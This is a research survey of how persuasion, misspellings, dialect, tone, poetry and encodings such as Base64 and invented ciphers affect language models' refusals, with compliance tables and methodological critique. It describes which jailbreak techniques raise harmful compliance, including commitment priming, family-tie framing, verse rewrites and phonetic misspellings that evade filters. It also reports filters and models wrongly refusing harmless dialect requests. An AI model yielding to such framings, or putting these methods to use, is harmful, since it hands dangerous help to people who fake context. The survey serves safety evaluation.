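Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason before answering. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances, including an opioid, a stimulant and an anabolic steroid. The researchers ran 126,000 conversations, 500 per combination. The models complied with 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

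Newer models often give part of an answer, so a judge model sorted the responses into three levels. A response showed no compliance if the model refused, partial if it named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities and temperatures, and full if it gave those details. The judge's ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the raters checked 70 conversations. It also describes the 35.3% as compliance "in some capacity", so the overall figures appear to combine partial answers with full ones.

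| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Six substances (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A respected expert | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | An easier request, which the model grants first | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour from the user | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
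| Scarcity | Time pressure | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family tie | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

In each cell, the first number is compliance with the control and the second is compliance with the persuasive prompt. In 2026, all seven principles raised compliance overall. The effect was positive in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant in 19. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle.

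### What the controls reveal

The lidocaine results for liking show why a matched control matters. GPT-4o mini answered the bare question, which is the control in the commitment condition, 0.7% of the time. It answered 99.6% of the time when the prompt praised the model, and 99.9% of the time with the matched control, which praised humans instead but was otherwise worded the same. Something in the shared wording caused the increase, and the flattery added nothing. Comparing the flattering prompt only with the bare question would have wrongly attributed the increase to flattery.

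The 2026 controls also differ widely, from 19% to 57%, although all asked the same three models about the same six substances. This 38-point spread is larger than the effect of any principle. The bare question succeeded 47% of the time, while the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity succeeded between 26% and 45% of the time. On average, then, users did no better with any of these four than by just asking, and usually did worse. The settings and preambles in those prompts seem to have made the models more cautious, and the persuasive cue only partly offset this.

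A matched control therefore tests something narrower than a mutation test does. It shows whether a cue has an effect when everything else stays the same, and in these experiments the cue nearly always had one. A mutation test compares the whole rewritten prompt with the base prompt, which shows whether the rewrite gets past a refusal that the base prompt would have met. SORRY-Bench compares prompts in this second way, so its gains of 50 points or more for GPT-4o do not measure the same thing as the 16 points in the 2026 experiment.

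### Borderline targets and two-turn prompts

Meincke and colleagues tested a larger set of substances and kept six that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This makes an effect easier to detect, since persuasion can't raise compliance that is already at 100% and may not visibly raise compliance that is at zero. But it also means that the 16-point rise, from 35.3% to 51.3%, applies to borderline requests. That rise multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If the same multiplier held for a request that a model grants 1% of the time, persuasion would raise that to only 1.9%. Nobody knows whether it does, and the 10 combinations in the GPT-4o pilot where compliance stayed at zero suggest that persuasion doesn't weaken some refusals at all.

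The commitment condition has a different problem because, strictly speaking, it doesn't reword the request. The user first asks an easier question on a similar subject, the model answers it, and the user then makes the real request in the same words as the control. Only the preceding conversation changes, and it now contains an answer of the kind the user wants. Commitment also had the largest effect of the seven conditions, at 36 points, compared with an average of about 12 for the other six.

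An earlier exchange can change compliance even when it involves no persuasion. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models on 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. When the models had first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic, all nine complied less often, by 18 points on average. Comparing a two-turn prompt with a one-turn control therefore mixes the effect of commitment with the effect of any earlier exchange. Because the neutral exchange lowered compliance in Jordan's data, this comparison may hide part of the increase caused by commitment.

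In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model argue with another over five turns and got the second model to write essays that it refused to write when asked directly.

### Do models respond to different kinds of persuasion?

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each model has its own pattern of susceptibility to persuasion. The researchers had a model without safety training rewrite the 520 AdvBench requests according to Cialdini's seven principles, then sent the results to six open models. A request counted as a success if any of its seven rewrites worked, but the plain version got only one attempt. The last column of the table therefore applies the formula for repeated attempts to the plain rate, to show the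 success rate that seven independent tries could have reached without persuasion.

| Model | Plain request | Any of seven rewrites | Seven tries at the plain rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 19% | 72% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 66% | 81% |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 30% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 29% | 5% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 28% | 10% |

Some requests are harder than others, so real repeated tries would succeed less often than the last column shows, and its figures are best read as an upper limit on the effect of luck. Luck could account for the whole increase for Vicuna, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, but not for the other three models, where the rewrites must have helped.

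Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues compared persuasion principles by averaging a score for how much harmful information each response contained. Scarcity scored highest for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority for Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity for DeepSeek-R1. Authority scored lowest for Llama 3, and reciprocity scored lowest for the other five. Because one model wrote all the prompts, with a single rewrite per request and principle and no matched controls, these rankings may partly reflect how well that model writes an appeal to scarcity. Given how much the controls in the Wharton experiments differed, the idea that each model has its own persuasive "fingerprint" is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

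Jordan's main experiment gives better evidence that models differ, though it tests a technique that needs two turns. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone asks for too much, is refused and then makes a smaller request. Zeng and colleagues list it as a way of wording a single message, but Jordan carried it out over two turns, with real refusals. Compliance with the smaller request rose from 29% to 66% on Claude Opus 5 and fell from 25% to 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Model size doesn't explain the difference. Neither does the developer alone, since compliance rose on four Anthropic models and fell on a fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5.

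Even successive versions of one model can differ in how easily they are persuaded. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) sent single persuasive prompts to three Anthropic models and counted a prompt as successful only when at least four of five judges called the response harmful. The success rate was 0.42% on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1, the newer of the two Fable models. All three rates are far below GPT-4o's in SORRY-Bench, though the prompts and scoring differ.

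Persuasion can also backfire. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that "compliance rates plummet" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so their group had to make its prompts subtler. In some conversations, the models wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. The 16-point effect was therefore measured with prompts that the researchers had adjusted to avoid this reaction, and the cruder appeals an ordinary user might write could be less effective.

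### Persuasion in Indian languages

In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion works outside English. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 300 harmful questions with six techniques from Zeng and colleagues' catalogue, then translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi with Google Translate, which gave 7,200 prompts. They tested five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as compliance.

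Average compliance was 72% in Hindi, 67% in Marathi, 66% in Bengali and 59% in Punjabi, compared with 66% for the same prompts in English. Across the four Indian languages, authority endorsement (71%) and logical appeal (69%) worked best. Confirmation bias, which invites the model to agree with something the user already believes, worked worst, at 57%. In English, misrepresentation worked best, at 74%.

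Hindi's lead comes from one model, Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which its developers trained mainly on Hindi and English. It complied with 68% of prompts in Hindi, 26% in Bengali and 23% in Punjabi. Without it, Bengali leads with 76%, and Hindi and Marathi follow at about 74%. Mondal and colleagues suspect that the low rates reflect poor command of the language more than caution, because short or incoherent answers rarely score a 4. In a small test that supports this explanation, they required English answers to Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, and compliance rose from 69% to 82%.

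Three of the models were also given plain versions of the same questions in the Indian languages. Compared with these, the persuasive prompts raised compliance by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and 32 on Gemma3-4B, but only 11 on Llama-3.1-8B, which already complied with many of the plain questions. As in SORRY-Bench, the comparison is with plain requests instead of matched controls.

The absolute compliance rates are probably somewhat too high. Of 400 responses labelled by both the judge and human annotators, the judge marked 73% as compliant and the humans marked 67%. The ten topics also include political lobbying and tailored financial advice, which many people would want a chatbot to help with. Compliance was lowest for hate speech, between 39% and 50%. All five models are small. In a narrower test on questions about physical harm, GPT-4o mini and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B each complied with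 about 46% of the persuasive prompts.

### Does a stated reason change the request?

All these studies treat extra compliance as a failure, but a serious objection is that some of it is good judgment, because people's reasons for asking affect how a sensible person would respond. A pharmacist will discuss dangerous drug combinations with a nurse but hesitate with an anonymous caller who uses the same words. By this argument, a prompt that says the user is a nurse gives the model new information, so the model is answering a different request.

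Users' expectations give some support to the objection. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, surveyed people about everyday requests that were ambiguous or open to misuse. Respondents disagreed about which requests a model should answer, but many wanted some answered despite the risk. For such requests, a stated purpose is one of the few clues to the user's intent.

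A persuasive rewrite can also change the request itself. Several of Mondal and colleagues' sample rewrites turn a question about how to do something into a question about how other people do it, or what is known about it. Jordan had a model rewrite 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models that had refused the originals answered 263 of the new versions on every attempt. If a persuasive rewrite makes the same change, some of the extra compliance comes from asking for something milder, and the test has failed to preserve intent. SORRY-Bench's judging method partly guards against this.

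But the objection fits only some kinds of persuasion. Praise, time pressure and family ties give no reason to think that a request is safe, yet they still had an effect. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6% of requests for one steroid's recipe when they came from a stranger and 66% when they came from "your sister". Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that models comply more if the user says that people in a survey favoured doing so, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect.

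When a prompt does state a relevant job or purpose, the model can't check it, and anyone can type it. A claim is evidence of honesty only if honest users are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. Suppose that 30% of nurses mention their job when they ask about drug combinations, and 60% of people with bad intentions pretend to be nurses. The claim then halves the odds that the user is honest. Xu and colleagues found that a model acting as a filter can fail to account for this. It gave a harmful request the best possible rating because the user said the material was for training a company's security team.

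How much a model should trust an unverified claim therefore depends on the harm a mistake would cause. For a question about common medicines, believing the user is usually the better policy, and a test that counts an answer as a failure is too strict. The same policy is hard to defend for hate speech or help with a crime, which GPT-4o usually provided in SORRY-Bench when the prompts used misrepresentation.

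A person who is unsure about a request can also ask what it's for. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), mental health professionals said that models can't sort out the many reasons behind a request as a clinician would, and they wanted models to ask clarifying questions before refusing. Models get no credit for this in tests that score one response to one prompt. SORRY-Bench would count a clarifying question as a refusal, and Jordan's main measure counts it as non-compliance.

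## What do misspellings, slang, dialect and unusual style do to refusal?

Misspelling, slang, dialect and verse change how a request looks or sounds, but unlike persuasion, they mostly give the model no reason to help. Their effects on refusal vary widely. Ordinary typing errors change few decisions, turning some refusals into compliance and some compliance into refusals. Dialect alone has so far made little difference to whether chatbots refuse, though it can cause errors in the filters around them. Rewriting requests as poems raised average compliance by 35 percentage points across 25 models, but by only 3 points for Anthropic's.

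### What a typo changes

A language model receives a prompt as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into these chunks. A common word such as "kettle" is often a single token, while "ketle" may become two or three fragments that also occur in unrelated words. The model can usually infer the intended word from the fragments and the context, because the text it learned from is full of typos. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, suspect that safety training uses mostly standard spelling, so a model may understand a misspelled request and still fail to recognize it as one to refuse.

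*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured what typos do inside a model and whether they change its behaviour. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. In three small open models, a typo from hitting a neighbouring key turned this direction by 43° to 56° at the misspelled token, but the disturbance mostly faded within about ten tokens. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of "Crance", the direction at the end of the prompt turned by 44°, more than the average angle between two different prompts (35°), but the model still answered Paris.

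A behavioural test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, each with two misspelled versions, one with about three typos and one with a typo in every second word. A judge model compared the responses with those to the clean prompts. On the harmful prompts, the model's decision flipped in 27 of 294 comparisons, 15 times towards compliance and 12 times towards refusal. Chance alone would often produce a split this uneven, so the test gives no evidence that typos weaken refusal on balance. This fits the SORRY-Bench results, in which misspelling made little difference to most models.

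The flips towards compliance came mostly from prompts with a typo in every second word. For these prompts, David and colleagues report flip rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. These rates amount to about 22 flips, more than the 15 towards compliance, so they seem to include flips in both directions. If so, the lighter and more realistic errors caused only about 5 flips in 147 comparisons.

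Typos did more damage to a monitor that David and colleagues trained to flag malicious prompts from Llama's internal state. When set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts when they were spelled correctly and 85.4% when each contained about three typos. The monitor used only the model's state at the end of the user's message, and several of the typos were near the end. Monitors that used the whole message lost half a percentage point or less. Typos that hardly affect the model's own refusals could therefore weaken a company's protection.

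### Spelling by sound in mixed Hindi and English

People who text in a mixture of Hindi and English often spell English words as they sound, such as "dezain" for "design". Aswal and Jaiswal wrote 460 harmful prompts in three versions: English, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, and the same mixture with sensitive words misspelled by sound. The last column of the table excludes refusals and shows how many of the remaining answers to misspelled prompts addressed the original request.

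| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed and misspelled | Relevant answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

Misspelling the prompts raised compliance by 26 points for GPT-4o mini and 29 for Llama, and both models still understood nearly all the requests. Gemma and Mistral complied slightly less often and gave many irrelevant answers. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged about 61% of the English prompts but only 7% of the misspelled ones.

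These effects are much larger than those of the typos in *Latent Undertow*, probably because the researchers in this study chose which words to misspell, while ordinary typos can fall on any word. Their analysis of the models suggests that misspelling broke sensitive words into harmless-looking fragments, which had less influence on the response. The study didn't test misspelled English without Hindi, so it's unclear whether the misspellings would work on their own. All four models date from 2024, but Aswal and Jaiswal found a similar weakness in newer image generators, including one based on Gemini 3 Pro.

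### Slang and dialect

Benchmarks often use the term "dialect" loosely. Zeng and colleagues made the dialect prompts in AIR-BENCH 2024 by having GPT-4o reword requests in non-standard vocabulary and grammar, and people reviewed the results. The prompts were meant to imitate both speakers of other dialects and non-native speakers, and one begins "Mate, can ya spell out the steps". These prompts test how models respond to informal or irregular English in general. SORRY-Bench has similar prompts, and its slang versions weakened GPT-4o's refusals more than Qwen3.5-27B's.

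Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, used a model to translate 50 harmful prompts into Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese, then sent them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Translation alone succeeded with 0% to 8% of the prompts (at most 4 of the 50), compared with 0% to 2% in English. A few extra successes in such a small set don't show much of an effect.

There is less evidence about harmless requests. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models for one-sentence responses to 2,219 prompts drawn from Wikipedia text on gender, race, religion and politics. The instruction was in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, while the Wikipedia text stayed in standard English. In other versions, the instruction was in standard English and the user stated a race or nationality.

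Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B openly refused only 38 times across all versions, but it often avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It did this 95 times with the standard instruction, 116 times with African American English, 16 times with Singlish and 630 times when the user said he was Black.

African American English led to slightly more evasions than standard English with no identity stated, so sounding Black did not make Gemma more compliant than usual. Haq and Saldías nevertheless conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", because it led to far fewer refusals than a stated identity did. Each dialect was represented by a single sentence. The Singlish sentence may simply have made the task clearer, since a model that asks for the full prompt may be confused by a fragment rather than cautious about its subject. The much larger result, for users who said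 they were Black, concerns stated identity rather than dialect.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also reports a small difference in refusal rates. In a task based on tweets, Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English, often on the grounds that it should not profile or judge people. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost no prompts in either variety.

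The clearest evidence of unequal treatment comes from filters for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 translate 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image requests into five varieties of English. Because they tested both kinds, their results yield a harm gap if a flag counts as a refusal.

| Filter | Variety of English | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Harm gap |
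| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW-T | Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 56 points |
| NSFW-T | African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 56 points |
| NSFW-T | Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 32 points |
| LatentGuard | Standard American | 37.3% | 3.8% | 33 points |
| LatentGuard | African American | 52.4% | 8.1% | 44 points |

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged both harmful and harmless requests more often in African American English than in standard English. Its harm gap stayed the same, but it wrongly blocked harmless requests twice as often. In Chicano English, it also became much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It flagged harmless requests about as often in Indian English as in standard English, and less often in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues count LatentGuard's extra flags on harmful requests as bias, although its harm gap grew. OpenAI's moderation filter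 caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English, but 3.1 points fewer in African American English and 4.6 points fewer in Jamaican English.

To test whether filters react this way to any unusual text, Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the standard prompts until each was as different from the original as its dialect version, by a numerical measure of similarity. The effects of typos and dialects on the filters differed by up to 28 points, so unusual text alone doesn't explain the effect of dialect.

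Xu, Haq and Saldías, and Kim and colleagues all used language models to help write their dialect prompts, and SORRY-Bench did the same for its slang prompts. Models could therefore treat prompts written by native speakers better or worse than they treated these.

### Tone

In *Say It Differently* (2025), Panda and Rai changed the emotional tone of 512 harmful prompts from three existing collections, using 11 styles that included fearful, curious, compassionate, flattering and threatening. One method used a template to put fixed phrases around the original request, as in "I'm really worried about this. How do I descale a kettle?" In the other, called a contextual rewrite, GPT-4.1 reworded the whole prompt, which might give "I'm scared the white stuff in our kettle is making us ill. How can I get rid of it?" Contextual rewrites change more of the wording and can add a motive, so they overlap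 with persuasion.

The 16 models tested were mostly open ones from 2024. The table shows compliance on prompts from HarmBench, one of the three collections. For the last column, GPT-4.1 rewrote each styled prompt in a neutral tone before it went to the tested model.

| Model | Original | Template | Contextual rewrite | After neutralising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 21.0% |
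| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.5% | 23.5% | 63.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 11.5% | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 30.5% | 28.5% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 16 | 10.4% | 19.8% | 36.1% | 11.0% |

The best-known result, a rise of 57 points, comes from contextual rewrites on Llama-3.2-3B. But Panda and Rai also report much lower results for each style separately. On HarmBench, individual styles succeeded between 2.3% and 13.8% of the time, with an average of about 7%, which is lower than the average for the original prompts. The two sets of figures are consistent only if, in the first set, Panda and Rai counted a request as a success when any of its 11 styled versions worked.

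Trying all 11 tones therefore makes success more likely, but using a single tone works no better, on average, than asking plainly. At Llama-3.2-3B's original success rate of 7%, eleven independent tries would have a 55% chance of at least one success, so repetition could explain much of the model's rise. Curious, fearful and compassionate prompts succeeded slightly more often than the originals, at 12% to 14%. Threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive prompts succeeded less than 3% of the time.

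The neutralising step returned average compliance almost to its original level. Panda and Rai take this as evidence that style caused the successes. However, GPT-4.1 rewrites the whole prompt and may also soften the request or remove other tricks. This seems to have happened with JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreak prompts shared online. Llama-3.3-70B complied with 59.6% of the originals but only 14.6% of the neutralised prompts, so the step removed more than the added style. The test also included no harmless prompts, so it does not show whether neutralising spoils ordinary requests where tone matters, such as help with a condolence letter.

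### Poetry

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) turned harmful requests into verse and sent them to 25 models from nine companies. A harmless equivalent might replace the word "limescale" with an image, such as white stone growing where the water sings, and end with a request for step-by-step instructions for removing it.

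Twenty handwritten poems in English and Italian got unsafe answers 62% of the time, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results include no prose versions of these 20 requests, so we can't tell how much the verse contributed. The paper calls the poems the "Top 20", which suggests that the researchers picked them from a larger set.

The second experiment, which had a prose baseline, used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, into verse, with five of the handwritten poems as style examples. Average compliance rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse.

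| Company | Prose | Verse | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | +62 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | +57 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | +56 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | +49 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | +46 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | +38 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | +23 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | +7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | +3 |

The method worked on most companies' models but had little effect on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so "universal" is too strong a word. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less often with requests in verse than in prose. The handwritten poems worked better on some of these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 45% of them and 9.7% of the machine-written ones, though the two sets also covered different topics.

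Smaller models in the GPT-5 family complied less often than larger ones. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to.

Three open models judged the responses by majority vote, and the researchers report that the verdicts agreed strongly with human labels on 600 responses. All three judges were also among the models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. A response could count as unsafe for willingly engaging with a harmful request, so some of the successful attacks may have produced little usable detail. These problems could shift the absolute rates, but they are unlikely to explain the 35-point difference between prose and verse, because the same judges scored both.

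Follow-up work by the same laboratory suggests that word choice matters more than rhyme or rhythm. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, found that Qwen3-14B complied with 10.4% of prose prompts and 46.9% of poems. They then added or removed one poetic device at a time in 30 matched pairs. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse 5 of the 30 poems, and adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. In all 7, the researchers had to replace an explicitly harmful word with a synonym to make the rhyme. Moving explicit words from the prose into the poems consistently changed the outcomes, but swapping neutral words did not. The sample is small, but it suggests that a plain paraphrase without the explicit words might have much of the same effect as a poem.

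The broadest test on newer models is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), in which Galisai, Cifani and colleagues tested 31 models on prompts rewritten in five literary and scholarly styles, including theological debate and bureaucratic prose. Average compliance rose from 3.8% on the original prompts to about 55% on the rewritten ones. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, at 16.7%, while OpenAI's reached about 42%.

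Each prompt also included an analytical task, such as interpreting a text and reconstructing a method from it, so this is not a direct replication of the poetry result. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), also from the laboratory, notes that this kind of prompt combines a change of style with a fictional frame and a multi-stage task. The extra task may be why OpenAI's models did much worse than they had with verse, though the two studies also tested different sets of models.

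### Why typos and poems need separate figures

SORRY-Bench puts misspelling and role play in the same family, but a single average for style that also included poetry would be misleading. In *Latent Undertow*, typos raised compliance by a net 3 cases in 294, or about one point, while verse raised it by 35 points in the poetry study. The average of the two increases, 18 points, is far from both.

Typos changed the model's decision in 9% of comparisons, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the net figure is small. The share of decisions that change is the better measure of how consistently the model behaves, while the net change shows whether a mutation helps attackers. For verse, the two figures are probably much closer, because most of the changes go in one direction.

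It is also harder to preserve a prompt's intent in a poem than in a misspelled version. A reader can usually correct a typo and recover the exact request. The judge in *Latent Undertow* found that the models interpreted the misspelled prompt as meaning the same as the original in 94.6% of comparisons. A poem replaces most of the words, and the poems that Sorokoletova and colleagues studied were over three times as long as the prose. A different answer may therefore reflect the genre, the vocabulary, the length or a small change in what the prompt asks for.

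Some attacks sample many random variants of a prompt and keep whichever one works. Their success rates depend on how many variants are tried, so they don't measure how much a typical misspelling weakens refusal.

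## Does encoding a request defeat refusal, or only comprehension?

Encoding a request can make it unreadable, whereas a misspelled request is still recognisably English. In Base64, a format computers use to send files as text, "kettle" becomes "a2V0dGxl". Small models mostly fail to read such prompts, so their low compliance rates are weak evidence of safety. Models that can read them sometimes comply with requests they refuse in plain English, and do so more often when the encoding is new than when it is well known. High refusal rates are also hard to interpret, because some small models refuse even harmless requests when they are encoded.

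### Three outcomes

A model that receives an encoded harmful prompt may fail to read it, and then it produces nonsense or answers some other question. It may read the prompt and refuse, as o1 did in OpenAI's sample of reasoning. Or it may read the prompt and comply. If it reads a share $d$ of the prompts and complies with a share $c$ of those it reads, its compliance rate is

$$C = d \times c$$

A test that sends only harmful prompts usually measures $C$ and counts everything else as refusal. A model that understands every prompt and complies with 5% of them then gets the same score as a model that understands 10% and complies with half of those. The second model would become much more dangerous if its developer trained it to understand the encoding.

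Maddula (2026) counted misreadings separately in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*. A program altered 300 harmful requests in six ways, and five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters responded to every version. A judge model labelled most of the 10,500 responses, while a simple rule picked out short refusals. The table leaves out one version that combined several changes, and a few responses that fitted no label.

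| Surface form | Complied | Safe response | Misread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain English | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Added emoji | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike Cyrillic letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Leetspeak ("k377l3") | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Base64 reduced compliance mainly because the models misread the requests, so the first column alone doesn't show that it makes them safer. Of the 343 requests the models complied with in plain text, they misread 299 in Base64 and responded safely to only 34. Mistral 7B complied with 91% of plain requests and misread 97% of the Base64 ones. It often said it had decoded the text and then answered a different question, such as when it gave a recipe for tomato sauce in reply to a request about attacking a database.

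The misreading rates may be somewhat too high, since a human annotator checked 29 of these labels on the hardest prompts and confirmed 19. The safe responses are also hard to interpret, because Maddula counted any short refusal as safe, even if the model had not understood the request. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses to about 73% of the Base64 prompts. But the same model decoded none of the 50 Base64 prompts in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) leaves it out of a Base64 test because it can't decode Base64. If the model couldn't read Maddula's requests, it was probably refusing because of the format.

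### CipherChat

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of encoding, tested a method called CipherChat on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in English and Chinese. Each prompt explained a cipher and included sample exchanges in which the assistant gave harmful answers. For English requests about crime, people checked whether 50 replies per cipher were natural and relevant, and GPT-4 judged how many replies in the full set were unsafe.

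| Surface form | GPT-3.5: relevant | GPT-3.5: unsafe | GPT-4: relevant | GPT-4: unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ASCII codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Atbash | 0% | – | 24% | – |

GPT-4 could converse in three of the four ciphers and gave unsafe answers in all three. GPT-3.5 could converse only in ASCII codes, and only about half the time. Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models respond less safely in cipher.

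In ASCII codes, GPT-3.5's $d$ was about 0.48 and its unsafe rate 37.2%, so the formula gives a $c$ of about 0.78. For GPT-4, $d$ was 1 and $c$ about 0.68. These figures are rough because they come from samples of different sizes, but GPT-3.5's lower unsafe rate evidently came from being worse at reading and writing ASCII codes, not from being more careful.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the ciphers were only partly responsible. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful sample answers with harmless ones, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 2.0% with ASCII codes and from 73.4% to 25.6% with the Caesar cipher. The harmful samples and the mention of a cipher could also defeat refusal without any encoding. When the prompt included both but everything, including the request, was in plain language, GPT-4's unsafe rate was 70.9%, about the same as with ASCII codes.

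Models that can read a cipher don't always comply with requests written in it. Claude 2 gave relevant replies to 96% of the ASCII prompts, and none were unsafe. Greater capability can expose a model to encoded attacks by raising $d$, but the compliance rate also depends on $c$, which training can lower.

### Familiar and invented encodings

Handa and colleagues measured decoding and compliance separately on four models from 2024. They took 50 requests from AdvBench and added a sentence to each that nudged the model towards a harmful answer. In each cell below, the first number is the share of prompts the model decoded, and the second is the share of its responses that a judge model classified as unsafe. ROT13 is a Caesar shift of 13 places.

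| Surface form | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain English with the nudge | – / 0% | – / 8% | – / 48% | – / 66% |
| Base64 | 100% / 10% | 86% / 46% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 16% |
| ROT13 | 98% / 24% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 6% |
| Leetspeak | 92% / 24% | 92% / 48% | 72% / 44% | 6% / 72% |
| A scheme of the researchers' own | 98% / 40% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 90% / 88% |

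GPT-4o could read both Base64 and the invented scheme almost perfectly, but it gave unsafe answers four times as often with the invented scheme, so comprehension can't explain the difference. Handa and colleagues argue that developers can add common encodings to safety training but can't anticipate every scheme an attacker might invent. That would explain why GPT-4o refused the 2024 Base64 prompts more reliably than prompts in the invented scheme, but they couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the training data.

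The Llama results are harder to interpret because Llama-3.1-8B fully decoded only 6% of the leetspeak prompts but gave unsafe answers to 72%. Handa and colleagues found on inspection that models often recover part of a sentence and infer the rest, so a strict decoding test understates $d$. Llama-3.1-8B also gave unsafe answers to 66% of the plain prompts, so the encoding did little to weaken its refusals.

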